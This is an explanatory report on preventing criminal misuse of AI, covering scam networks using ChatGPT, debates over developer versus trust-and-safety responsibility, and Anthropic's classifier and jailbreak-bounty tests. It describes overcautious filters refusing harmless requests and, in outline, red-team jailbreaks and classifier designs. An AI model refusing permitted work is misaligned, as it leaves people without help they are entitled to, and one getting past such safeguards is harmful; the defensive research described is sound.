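# Preventing the deliberate misuse of AI systems: what developers and trust and safety teams can each do

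## What misuse is, and who is in a position to stop it

Misuse of an AI system, also called weaponisation, is a person's deliberate use of it to harm others. Fraudsters have language models write affectionate messages to strangers they mean to rob. Hackers have the same models debug malicious code, propagandists have them write comments for fake accounts, and some people use image models to make sexual pictures of children, or of adults who did not consent. Two groups are responsible for preventing this. Developers, the organisations that design, train and release models, can build in protections before anyone uses the product. Trust and safety teams write a service's rules and look for, investigate and ban people who break them. People in the field disagree about which group should do most of this work, and much of the disagreement is about what each group can see and when.

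### Misuse and malfunction

The simplest way to distinguish misuse from other problems with AI is to ask who causes the harm. In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for Stanford's course on trust and safety, Stamos (2026) uses this question to sort AI harms into four categories. In misuse, a person causes the harm using AI as a tool, as in deepfake fraud. In an accident, the system causes unintended harm, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The other two categories cover systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, and harms with no single culprit, such as mass job loss. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three broader categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

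The distinction matters because a misused system is usually working well. Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, says in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that the most common misuse he sees from scammers is basic translation. The translation may be good, so there is no bug to fix, and the same request from a hotel receptionist would be welcome. People who misuse AI also adapt. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who told ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, possibly because readers had begun to see them as a sign of AI writing.

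A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model past its safeguards, involves both a human who means harm and a failure of the system. It still makes sense to count this as misuse, since the harmful purpose came from the human. The person at the keyboard is sometimes acting under coercion, however. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes how Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar, posed online as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and targeted some 50,000 people in a month while supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks. Whoever ran the compound is mainly responsible for the deliberate harm in that case.

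### From developer to victim

Several parties can be involved before a model's misuse reaches a victim. The developer trains the model and offers access to it, either in its own app or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A deployer builds a product on a model that somebody else made. A reseller sells that product, or access to the model alone, sometimes to buyers the developer would have turned away. The result reaches the victim through a platform, a service where people post, share or sell things.

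The security nonprofit C4ADS traced such a chain with the Associated Press. The investigation, described in *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), began with interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about the software they used. C4ADS then downloaded some of it and read the source code to see which models it contained. One program, KT Smart Translation, combined four translation services based on language models, covering more than 100 languages, with a role-play chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A scammer could use it to log into Facebook, TikTok or a dozen other platforms and chat in a language he did not speak. Another suite, 007TG, included a tool that used more than 20 AI models to monitor employees, in this case the scam workers. Both vendors advertised on Telegram. C4ADS could find no registered company that matched KT's description of itself. C4ADS could tell from the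 code which models the tools included, but much less about how scammers used them, so Di Girolamo says only that the chatbot "likely" helps them deceive.

A developer has trouble seeing what happens further down a chain like this. It may receive a stream of translation requests from a business customer, and the vendors in this case presented their products as a way to help Chinese firms sell abroad. According to AP (2026), OpenAI banned three accounts based on information from reporters, so the decisive evidence came from outside the company. The blockchain analysts TRM Labs estimated that buyers of the two suites had by then taken in tens of millions of dollars. The network carriers that connect the compounds to the internet are even further upstream, and they told AP that they cannot see the content they carry.

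The chain can also be very short. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it without any company receiving the requests.

### The tools on each side

Developers have five main built-in safeguards. They can remove harmful material from the training data so that the model does not learn from it. According to Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, OpenAI removed sexual and violent content from the data for its image generator DALL-E 3. Developers can also use refusal training, which trains the model further on examples of requests it should decline. They can add a classifier, a separate program that scores requests or answers and blocks or flags those that look harmful, though its accuracy varies a good deal from test to test. They can leave out a feature that abusers would want, for example by selling an image editor that rejects photographs of real people. Finally, they can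 withhold a release from everyone or from all but a few chosen users.

Trust and safety teams mostly use their tools once people are using the service. Rules of use set out what the service forbids. Detection picks out suspicious accounts through automated tools or users' complaints. In an investigation, staff examine an account and others linked to it to work out who is behind them and what they are doing. A ban closes the account, while milder measures warn the user or limit access. An appeal lets users ask for a review of a decision they think is wrong. Referral hands a case to the police, who have powers of search and arrest that companies lack. Sharing intelligence means telling other companies which phone numbers, web addresses or accounts an offender uses.

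Built-in safeguards and detection overlap more than the usual debate suggests, so they are easier to tell apart by when they act than by the job titles of the people involved. A classifier is a built-in safeguard when it blocks a request and a detection tool when it flags a user who keeps sending such requests. Clifford describes the second use, in which repeated blocks mark a user as high-risk and may lead to a warning, reduced access or a ban. Stamos describes the whole process as a loop, in which staff use what they learn from live monitoring in training and in new classifiers. Some people also do both kinds of work. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Navigating Trust and Safety in the World of Generative AI*, OpenAI hired trust and safety experts to attack ChatGPT before its release, an exercise known as red teaming.

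### Two teams with the same name

"Trust and safety team" can mean two different groups, and arguments about responsibility often confuse them. The team inside an AI company can examine a user's prompts and uploaded files, the model's answers, and the account's other activity, but it does not automatically learn where the output went. The team at a platform sees posts, advertisements, profiles and complaints, but generally cannot tell how someone produced a text or what they asked a model for beforehand. Companies such as Google and Meta, which develop models and also run platforms, need both kinds of team.

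WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipient can read them, and its staff rely largely on how accounts behave and on chats that users report. WhatsApp detected and banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres, most of them in Southeast Asia, according to The Star's *Meta says working to thwart WhatsApp scammers* (2025). In an announcement quoted in Security Affairs' *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown*, Meta said that it did this in the first six months of 2025 and caught accounts before the centres could use them. If an account has not sent anything yet, WhatsApp can detect it only by other signs, such as how its owner registered it. An AI company has no comparable information about those accounts.

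OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that offenders mostly used OpenAI's models in the middle of an operation, after they had obtained internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they distributed finished posts or malware.

### One fraud, seen from each position

One example is a romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait". According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers who were very likely in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fictitious dating and escort service, "Klub Romantis". They paid to run these on social media, using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts" to target Indonesian men. The advertisements linked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There, a "mentor" used messages that ChatGPT wrote and translated to press them to pay for a series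 of increasingly expensive "missions". When a victim had paid all he could, the scammers blocked him.

| Party | What it could see | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests for advertising copy, chats that the scammers pasted in for translation, their internal reports on each target | From the first advertisement, though early requests looked like ordinary marketing |
| Social network that sold the advertisements | The advertisement, the paying account, the keywords, the link | Once the advertisement ran |
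| Telegram | The accounts and the chats, which it does not encrypt end to end by default | After the target followed the link |
| Banks and payment services | The transfers, without the story behind them | When the victim paid |
| Victim | One conversation in full, with a person who did not exist | Throughout, without knowing what it was |

OpenAI had the earliest view of the scam and probably the widest, but what it saw early on was weak evidence of fraud, because real dating agencies also ask for advertising copy. The clearer signs were reports that listed a "kill" value for each target, meaning the sum to aim for in the final extraction, and a user who asked for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". The reports covered existing targets, so they could only appear once the fraud was under way. OpenAI also did not see the money arrive. Its figures of hundreds of targets at a time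 and thousands of dollars a day are based on what the scammers typed, which the company says it could not verify.

Scammers limit what each platform can see by moving their targets from one platform to another. In the operation described in OpenAI's *Wrong Number*, a text message invited recipients to WhatsApp, where somebody passed them to a "mentor" on Telegram. An AI company may also see only part of the activity, because offenders increasingly appear to use several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

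This is why so many cases begin with a tip. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another network in Cambodia, which OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. Once investigators had found the network's ChatGPT accounts, they could see evidence hidden from a messaging service: the forging of passports and legal notices, and records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions that pointed to forced labour. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information back to industry partners and the authorities. These exchanges can involve more than two companies. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed web domains that it attributed to an Iranian propaganda operation. OpenAI used that report to find related ChatGPT accounts and an Instagram account, which Meta then tied to an Iranian campaign from 2021. According to OpenAI, nobody had publicly connected the two operations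 before.

Nearly all of this evidence about what an AI company can see comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its monitoring is useful. Even so, OpenAI writes that such insights can strengthen other defences but "cannot replace them".

The victim, last in the chain, can sometimes stop a scam too. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. This estimate counts uses and doesn't measure how many people checked before they paid.

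### Before chatbots

Content moderation developed with the commercial internet, long before generative AI. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes the older practice as reactive: staff removed content after users flagged it, or answered legal requests after the harm. Its most important technical tool was the perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image that stays much the same when the file is resized or recompressed. Once one company has identified an abuse image, others can find copies by comparing fingerprints. This worked well when a fairly small number of child abuse images, several hundred thousand by an estimate the paper cites, kept circulating. Platforms built a similar shared database for terrorist material, which by early 2024 covered about 408,000 distinct images, videos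 and texts. Image generators make this method less effective because each new picture has a fingerprint that no database holds.

The best-known early case of a developer withholding a model to prevent misuse is GPT-2. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version, saying the full model could be misused for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied how people might use it. By August two Brown University graduates had trained their own copy, so the delay could have held back misuse for a few months at most. Critics called the staged release a publicity stunt and an obstacle to research, while others thought it was sensible practice for more dangerous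 models. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That doesn't show whether the delay worked, since it may have prevented misuse or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

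## The arguments about who should carry the responsibility

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the clearest case against relying on built-in safeguards. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things, and conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Their critics accept a good part of this reasoning.

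### Harm depends on context

Their first premise is that whether an output does harm usually depends on how someone uses it. A phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or file, may say only that a project deadline is close and the details are attached. An ordinary manager might send the same words, because the malicious part is in the link or file rather than the text.

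The second premise is that the model lacks this information. It sees the request for an email but not the attachment, and an attacker can easily leave out anything incriminating. The model must then either write such emails for everyone, including phishers, or refuse everyone, including marketing departments. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences should mainly be placed where the attack arrives. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, which engineers have improved over a couple of decades and which work whether a human or a model wrote the text.

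Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is separate from the complaint about jailbreaks, which they think developers might be able to fix. It would apply even to a model that never broke its rules, because the phisher doesn't ask the model to break any. Likewise, a model that refused to write anything false would still be useful to propagandists, who could have it summarise real news stories accurately and add the misleading framing themselves.

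*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Safety work on the most advanced AI models, by contrast, typically looks at what a model can do apart from any particular application.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build safety into the model. An investigator can judge an account on hundreds of requests instead of one, and can infer the user's intent from an attack that has already happened, such as a propaganda campaign on social media. They would therefore require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would shift work from the people who train models to the trust and safety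 team in the same company, as well as to email providers. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

They later repeated and widened the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call refusal training extremely brittle and say this is unlikely to change. They break a phishing attack into four tasks: scanning social media for personal details, choosing targets, writing the messages and exploiting the accounts with stolen passwords. They write that none of these tasks is inherently malicious, which is hard to accept of the last one but true of the others. Their point is that the tasks are combined into something harmful only in the attacker's own code.

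Narayanan and Kapoor object to telling the model more about the user as a remedy, because the model would need extensive access to personal data. They argue that this would break the security principle of giving software no more access than it needs and give attackers something new to steal. They acknowledge that refusal training has reduced harmful outputs and can "create friction against casual threat actors".

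By 2026 their criticism had shifted from refusal training to government limits on which models companies may release. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that such limits gain a few months at most, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. They would prefer spending on resilience (the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it), for example by paying for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids. They accept that restricting access to the strongest systems might help in the short run.

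They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires many bodies to act together, while only one is needed to restrict a few AI companies. This complicates the case for downstream defences. If protection depends on thousands of hospitals and school districts, each has to find the money and staff, and some won't.

### O'Keefe's reply and two test cases

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe answered the original essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety Is Sometimes a Model Property*. His conclusion, which he calls "boring", is that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the product or the setting where people use it. He thinks that finding the best place takes skill and careful consideration, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other don't help.

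A request for a short message telling an accountant that an invoice is overdue and the details are in the attachment could come from a fraudster or from a supplier waiting to be paid, and nothing in the request shows which. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a refusal here would be a guess, and O'Keefe's position allows for this. The model could refuse a cruder request, such as one for a message that impersonates a bank to collect passwords, but the fraudster could rephrase it in a minute.

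A sexual image of a child is the opposite case. No purpose would make it acceptable, so the model doesn't need to know why the user wants it. Downstream defences are also weak, because platforms never see an image the user keeps private, and fingerprint matching will miss a new image if the user posts it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this exception themselves and say it is important to train models to refuse such requests. They make another for copyrighted text that a model has memorised and can reproduce.

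Both essays therefore give the same answer in both cases and disagree about how much lies in between. Intimate images of adults fall in between. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual ones as an exception too, then withdrew this when a reader pointed out that the model cannot detect whether the person consented. A developer who wants to prevent such images has to block all nudity. Many do, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the tradeoff worthwhile, but they think a refusal to write any emails would be hard to justify. The model lacks context for both images and emails, and the answers differ because people can do without AI-generated nudes more easily than without help with email. This concedes much of O'Keefe's point, since missing context alone doesn't settle where a safeguard should go.

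The second premise also looks less secure than it did in 2024. Offenders can supply the context themselves, as the "Date Bait" scammers did with ChatGPT. And when a single AI agent carries out several stages of an attack, it has access to the combination that Narayanan and Kapoor located in the attacker's code. A careful attacker can still divide the stages among separate accounts or models. Researchers would have to measure how often the model lacks the context, which probably varies by type of crime.

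### The case for developers first

The principle of safety by design, by contrast, supports giving developers more of the responsibility. Callegari, in *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety* (2024), describes it as building safety measures into every stage of a product's development to anticipate risks early. Her example is an AI system that declines a request that could affect children. Trust and safety professionals brought this approach from social media. Stamos says their field has decades of operational experience with problems that AI safety researchers are just discovering. Callegari cites the AI expert Henry Ajder, who hopes the field's lessons will keep AI developers from repeating the big platforms' foundational mistakes.

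One reason to start with developers is that they know the system best, at least before release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists seven tasks for which only the developer of a leading model could take primary responsibility. They include checking the training data for security vulnerabilities, protecting the model against jailbreaks, giving it to the government for testing before release, and monitoring use for illicit requests, which is trust and safety work. The list is a good argument for giving AI companies a large share of the responsibility, but some of the work it assigns them continues after release.

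A developer knows its own system best, but it may not look for the most serious ways to misuse it. If testers find that a model gives out dangerous information, the company can fix the problem and avoid bad press, so it has a reason to look. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the incentive reverses when testers build the most powerful hacking tool they can around a model. The company might then learn that its product can run an attack it can't prevent, so it is better off not knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead such testing.

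Developers can also act once for all users, since a safeguard in the model protects even people who reach it through a small deployer with no safety staff. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes supporters' argument that measures taken during training and release can reduce the risks of many later uses, and that the model is the most efficient place to stop outputs that are harmful in themselves. The essay itself leans more toward the critics' view.

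A developer's mistakes in setting safeguards affect all users. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, states the general problem in a heading: "More Upstream Interventions are More Blunt". In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Fable, a model with strong hacking abilities and strict safeguards. Two security professionals writing for the SANS Institute tried it for their own work and "rapidly hit a wall".

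Finally, developers profit from their models. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this gives developers a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse, though they see no legal tool to enforce it. Carmakers have a related duty to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even where the law or a contract forbids it. By analogy, an AI company couldn't meet its duty by banning fraud in its terms of use. But profit is a stronger reason for developers to pay than for them to act, since a developer could pay for better email scanning and leave the scanning to somebody else.

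### The least-cost avoider

Economists who study liability would place it on the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply, which they call the "least-cost avoider", according to an article on securities law from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If a stockbroking firm breaks securities rules while using a general AI model, the Cato Institute thinks the firm was probably better placed than the developer to prevent this, because it may have a dedicated compliance team.

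The test assigns responsibility for misuse to different parties depending on the crime. For a phishing email it is probably the email provider, which can inspect the link. For a sexual image of a child it is the developer, because refusing to produce the image deprives no legitimate user of anything. Romance fraud is harder to assign, because the AI company may have the better evidence while the bank can stop the transfer. A company's role can also be unclear. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) notes that the developers of leading models also run infrastructure, sell products to consumers and use their own models for tasks such as content moderation.

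The party that can prevent misuse at the lowest cost may have no reason to act unless it has to pay for the harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of credit cards. American law lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, so financial institutions have reason to invest in security. Spier and Van Loo (2025) also look to economics for a way to hold platforms accountable for harm while preserving their social benefits.

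*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) considers how far this reasoning should extend to developers. Tort law governs compensation for injuries. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its model enabled even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a malware seller reaches many more computers. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable in either case merely for releasing the model.

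Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer. A company that had to pay for all the harm but collected only part of the benefit would block too much. If it were liable whenever someone used information about medicine doses for self-harm, it might train its model to "clam up far more often than is desirable". Defenders of strict liability answer that the government could subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to withhold a particular piece of code that someone might misuse. Only a subsidy for providing that code in the right circumstances would help, and he doubts that a legislature will create one.

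He also rejects the opposite extreme, no liability for misuse at all, as "indefensible". He prefers negligence, under which a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care, though he leaves open how much care developers must take to prevent misuse. He worries that any liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks. Ball instead proposes protecting developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse if they let a private body, overseen by government, check that they meet a heightened standard of care.

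### The trade-off between misuse and use

The cost of prevention includes what honest users lose. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and offer a way to calculate it, as the product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

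If the product is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than it destroys value, before counting what it costs to run. (Their prose defines the second ratio the other way up at one point, but only the version in their equation gives this result.)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives one phishing request for every 1,000 honest requests for an email, and that a phishing email does 50 times as much harm as an honest email does good. The Value Ratio is 0.05. A classifier blocks 60% of the phishing requests and 5% of the honest ones, and each block prevents all the harm of a phishing email or loses all the value of an honest one. The Targetedness Ratio is then 12 and the product is 0.6, so the classifier does more harm than good. If engineers can reduce the false positives to 2%, the product rises to 1.5 and the classifier does more good than harm.

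Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing argument is, in effect, that no such improvement is possible. If honest and dishonest requests look identical, a classifier that blocks 60% of the dishonest ones also blocks 60% of the honest ones, so the Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product falls to 0.05. A request for a sexual image of a child is recognizable as misuse from its content, and blocking it prevents no legitimate use, so the product is very high. Most disputed cases fall between these two, where the answer depends on false-positive rates and how common the misuse is.

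Anderljung and Hazell expect measures taken later to be better targeted because more facts are available by then. They still support limiting what models can do or who can use them when later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted method exists. They also support such limits when the harm outweighs the benefit overall, as with DeepNude, an app that digitally undressed people in photographs.

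Image generators provide examples of badly targeted filters. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 rejected a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A filter on violent words would miss "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid", and a filter on sexual words might block a request for the breast stroke. Detecting AI output after the fact also produces errors. An early OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

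Anderljung and Hazell doubt that filtering single requests would work against phishing aimed at particular people. They suggest making advanced models available only through an API, logging suspicious requests and investigating users who keep making them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended something similar a year later, although Anderljung and Hazell had set out to defend restrictions on AI capabilities.

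### When a second layer is worth paying for

Two imperfect defences may prevent more misuse than either alone, which is a reason not to leave the whole job to the least-cost avoider. *Position* (2026), a paper on setting hard limits to what AI systems will do, recommends combining controls on training data, on the model itself and on its inputs and outputs, because each kind fails in characteristic ways. The benefit depends on whether the controls fail on the same cases.

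Suppose a built-in safeguard alone would stop 60% of the harm from some kind of fraud, and a platform's trust and safety team alone would stop 40%. How much they stop together depends on how often they catch the same cases. If they never do, no harm gets through. If their failures are independent, the safeguard lets 40% through and the platform misses 60% of that, which leaves 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. If the platform catches only cases that the safeguard also catches, 40% gets through, the same as with the safeguard alone.

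| Relation between the layers | Harm that both would stop | Harm that gets through | Harm that only the platform stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never catch the same case | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Their failures are independent | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| The platform catches only what the safeguard also catches | 40% | 40% | 0% |

The platform's contribution is its 40% catch rate minus the overlap, and this should be compared with its cost. Suppose the fraud would cause $500,000 of losses without intervention, and the platform's work costs $60,000. If failures are independent, the platform prevents a further $80,000 of losses and the work pays for itself. If the overlap is complete, it prevents no further losses. It breaks even at an overlap of 28%. The platform's own catch rate is 40% in all three cases, so it can't be used to decide whether to keep funding the work.

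Removing the safeguard, by contrast, would raise the harm that gets through from 40% to 60% even with complete overlap, because the safeguard stops cases that the platform misses. A company choosing which layer to cut would need to calculate how much more harm would get through without each one.

Two layers of protection will tend to overlap if they rely on the same evidence. If a model refuses requests with crude wording and a platform filters for the same wording, both will catch amateurs and miss professionals. There is less overlap if the model's safeguard checks the request and the platform checks how the account was paid for. Developers can also make platforms' work more effective. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that image generators add an invisible watermark, which doesn't prevent misuse by itself but helps platforms recognise AI-generated pictures and label or remove them.

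The 24% figure depends on what the platform's 40% measures. If the platform stops 40% of the fraud that reaches it, the safeguard has already removed its share, and the 24% follows without assuming that the two work independently. If the 40% refers to all the fraud that offenders attempt, the overlap between the two is still unknown. The safeguard's 60% may also be too high, because an offender refused by one model can try another, and the developer will still count him as stopped.

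Neither company can tell from its own records how often both layers miss the same cases, because those records cover only one layer. To find out, they would have to run the same cases through both layers and count how many got past each one and how many got past both.

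## Controlled tests of safeguards built into models

An AI company can run this kind of comparison on its own safeguards because it controls every layer and can send the same attack through each one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published detailed results from such comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested several companies' safeguards from outside.

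### Teaching a model to refuse

A language model trained only to predict text will answer a request for a poison recipe much as it answers a request for a bread recipe. Refusal training changes this in stages. Developers first decide which requests the model should decline. They collect examples of these, along with harmless requests that look similar, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. They then train the model to imitate good answers to both kinds. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings, because people couldn't score as many answers as the training requires.

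Developers also use adversarial training, in which staff or automated programs attack the model and the developer adds the attacks that worked to the training examples, with a refusal as the correct answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, point out weaknesses in both methods: raters are inconsistent and make systematic mistakes, developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough, and attackers keep finding approaches that the training did not cover.

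Refusal training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is less dependable than a fixed rule. It works best on requests that resemble the training examples. But it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and a trained model can answer the harmless part of a request and decline the rest.

### Building a classifier

A classifier is a separate program, so an attacker who talks the model into answering still has to get past it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without safety training then writes thousands of requests and answers for every category. Other programs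 translate and paraphrase these and rewrite them in the style of known attacks. The team adds a large set of harmless requests and trains a language model to tell harmful text from harmless text.

The input classifier scores the user's request before the model answers. The output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, updating the estimate after every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, and stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks without raising refusals by more than set limits, such as half a percentage point on one collection of real conversations.

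A third type, the probe, uses the model's internal activity. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They smooth the probe's scores over several tokens so that one odd word doesn't block an answer.

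In their final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then judges those by a weighted average of both scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only leads to a second check. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage checks whether the exchange is about a topic such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for attempts to get round the safeguards.

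Combining a probe with a classifier also made the system more accurate. The researchers tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than the two classifiers did.

### Anthropic's first tests

In the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took part actively. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets detailed answers across a whole subject. An automated grader compared each answer with what the model would have written without safeguards, and counted it as a success if it had at least half the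 detail. Participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues report that the most successful attempts mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

The prototype was too strict to sell, however, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic built a more lenient version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that adding the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions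 about chemistry.

Refusal training alone stopped only 14% of those machine-written attacks, which makes it look nearly useless. But Anthropic had removed attacks that failed even on a model without safety training, so the set contained only methods known to work on an unprotected model. The team also tested each layer on a sample of the human participants' attempts:

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
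|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training did little here too, though again the sample was unusual. The participants had written these prompts to get past classifiers, and had often changed the questions so much that even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer. Refusal training would probably do better on crude requests from ordinary users. On this sample, the output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed.

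In February 2025 Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, which a criminal could find out only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

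### The cheaper successor

Further testing showed a weakness in using separate classifiers for the question and the answer, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. It was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run, so they added the two-stage design and then the probe. Paid testers attacked each version. A breach counted as serious if the method drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the usual detail.

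| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaches | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. If the older classifiers still added about a quarter to the cost of running a model, the newest system would add less than 1%. The newest system's refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the researchers' rebuilt version of the older system. The improvement looks larger in the paper because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025.

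The evidence on security is weaker because breaches were rare. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four breaches in 198,000 attempts. If the newest system were no better, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that attempts were independent. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounties between some of the tests. No tester in the bounty programme got all eight answers from either two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did so with the version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

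Bypassing a model's safeguards can also make its answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% when the researchers used one method of bypassing the older classifiers, and to 49% when they used another. The difference worried them because an attacker might find a method that reduces accuracy less.

### How long a breach takes

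The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first with an already public method, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, which required a new method. This is a fortyfold improvement, but it is still only one working day for one specialist. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

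The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Protection varied greatly between companies, even among recent releases, and basic methods that anyone could find worked against some systems. More capable models were hardly any better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. The institute thinks that the money and effort a company puts into its defences matter much more.

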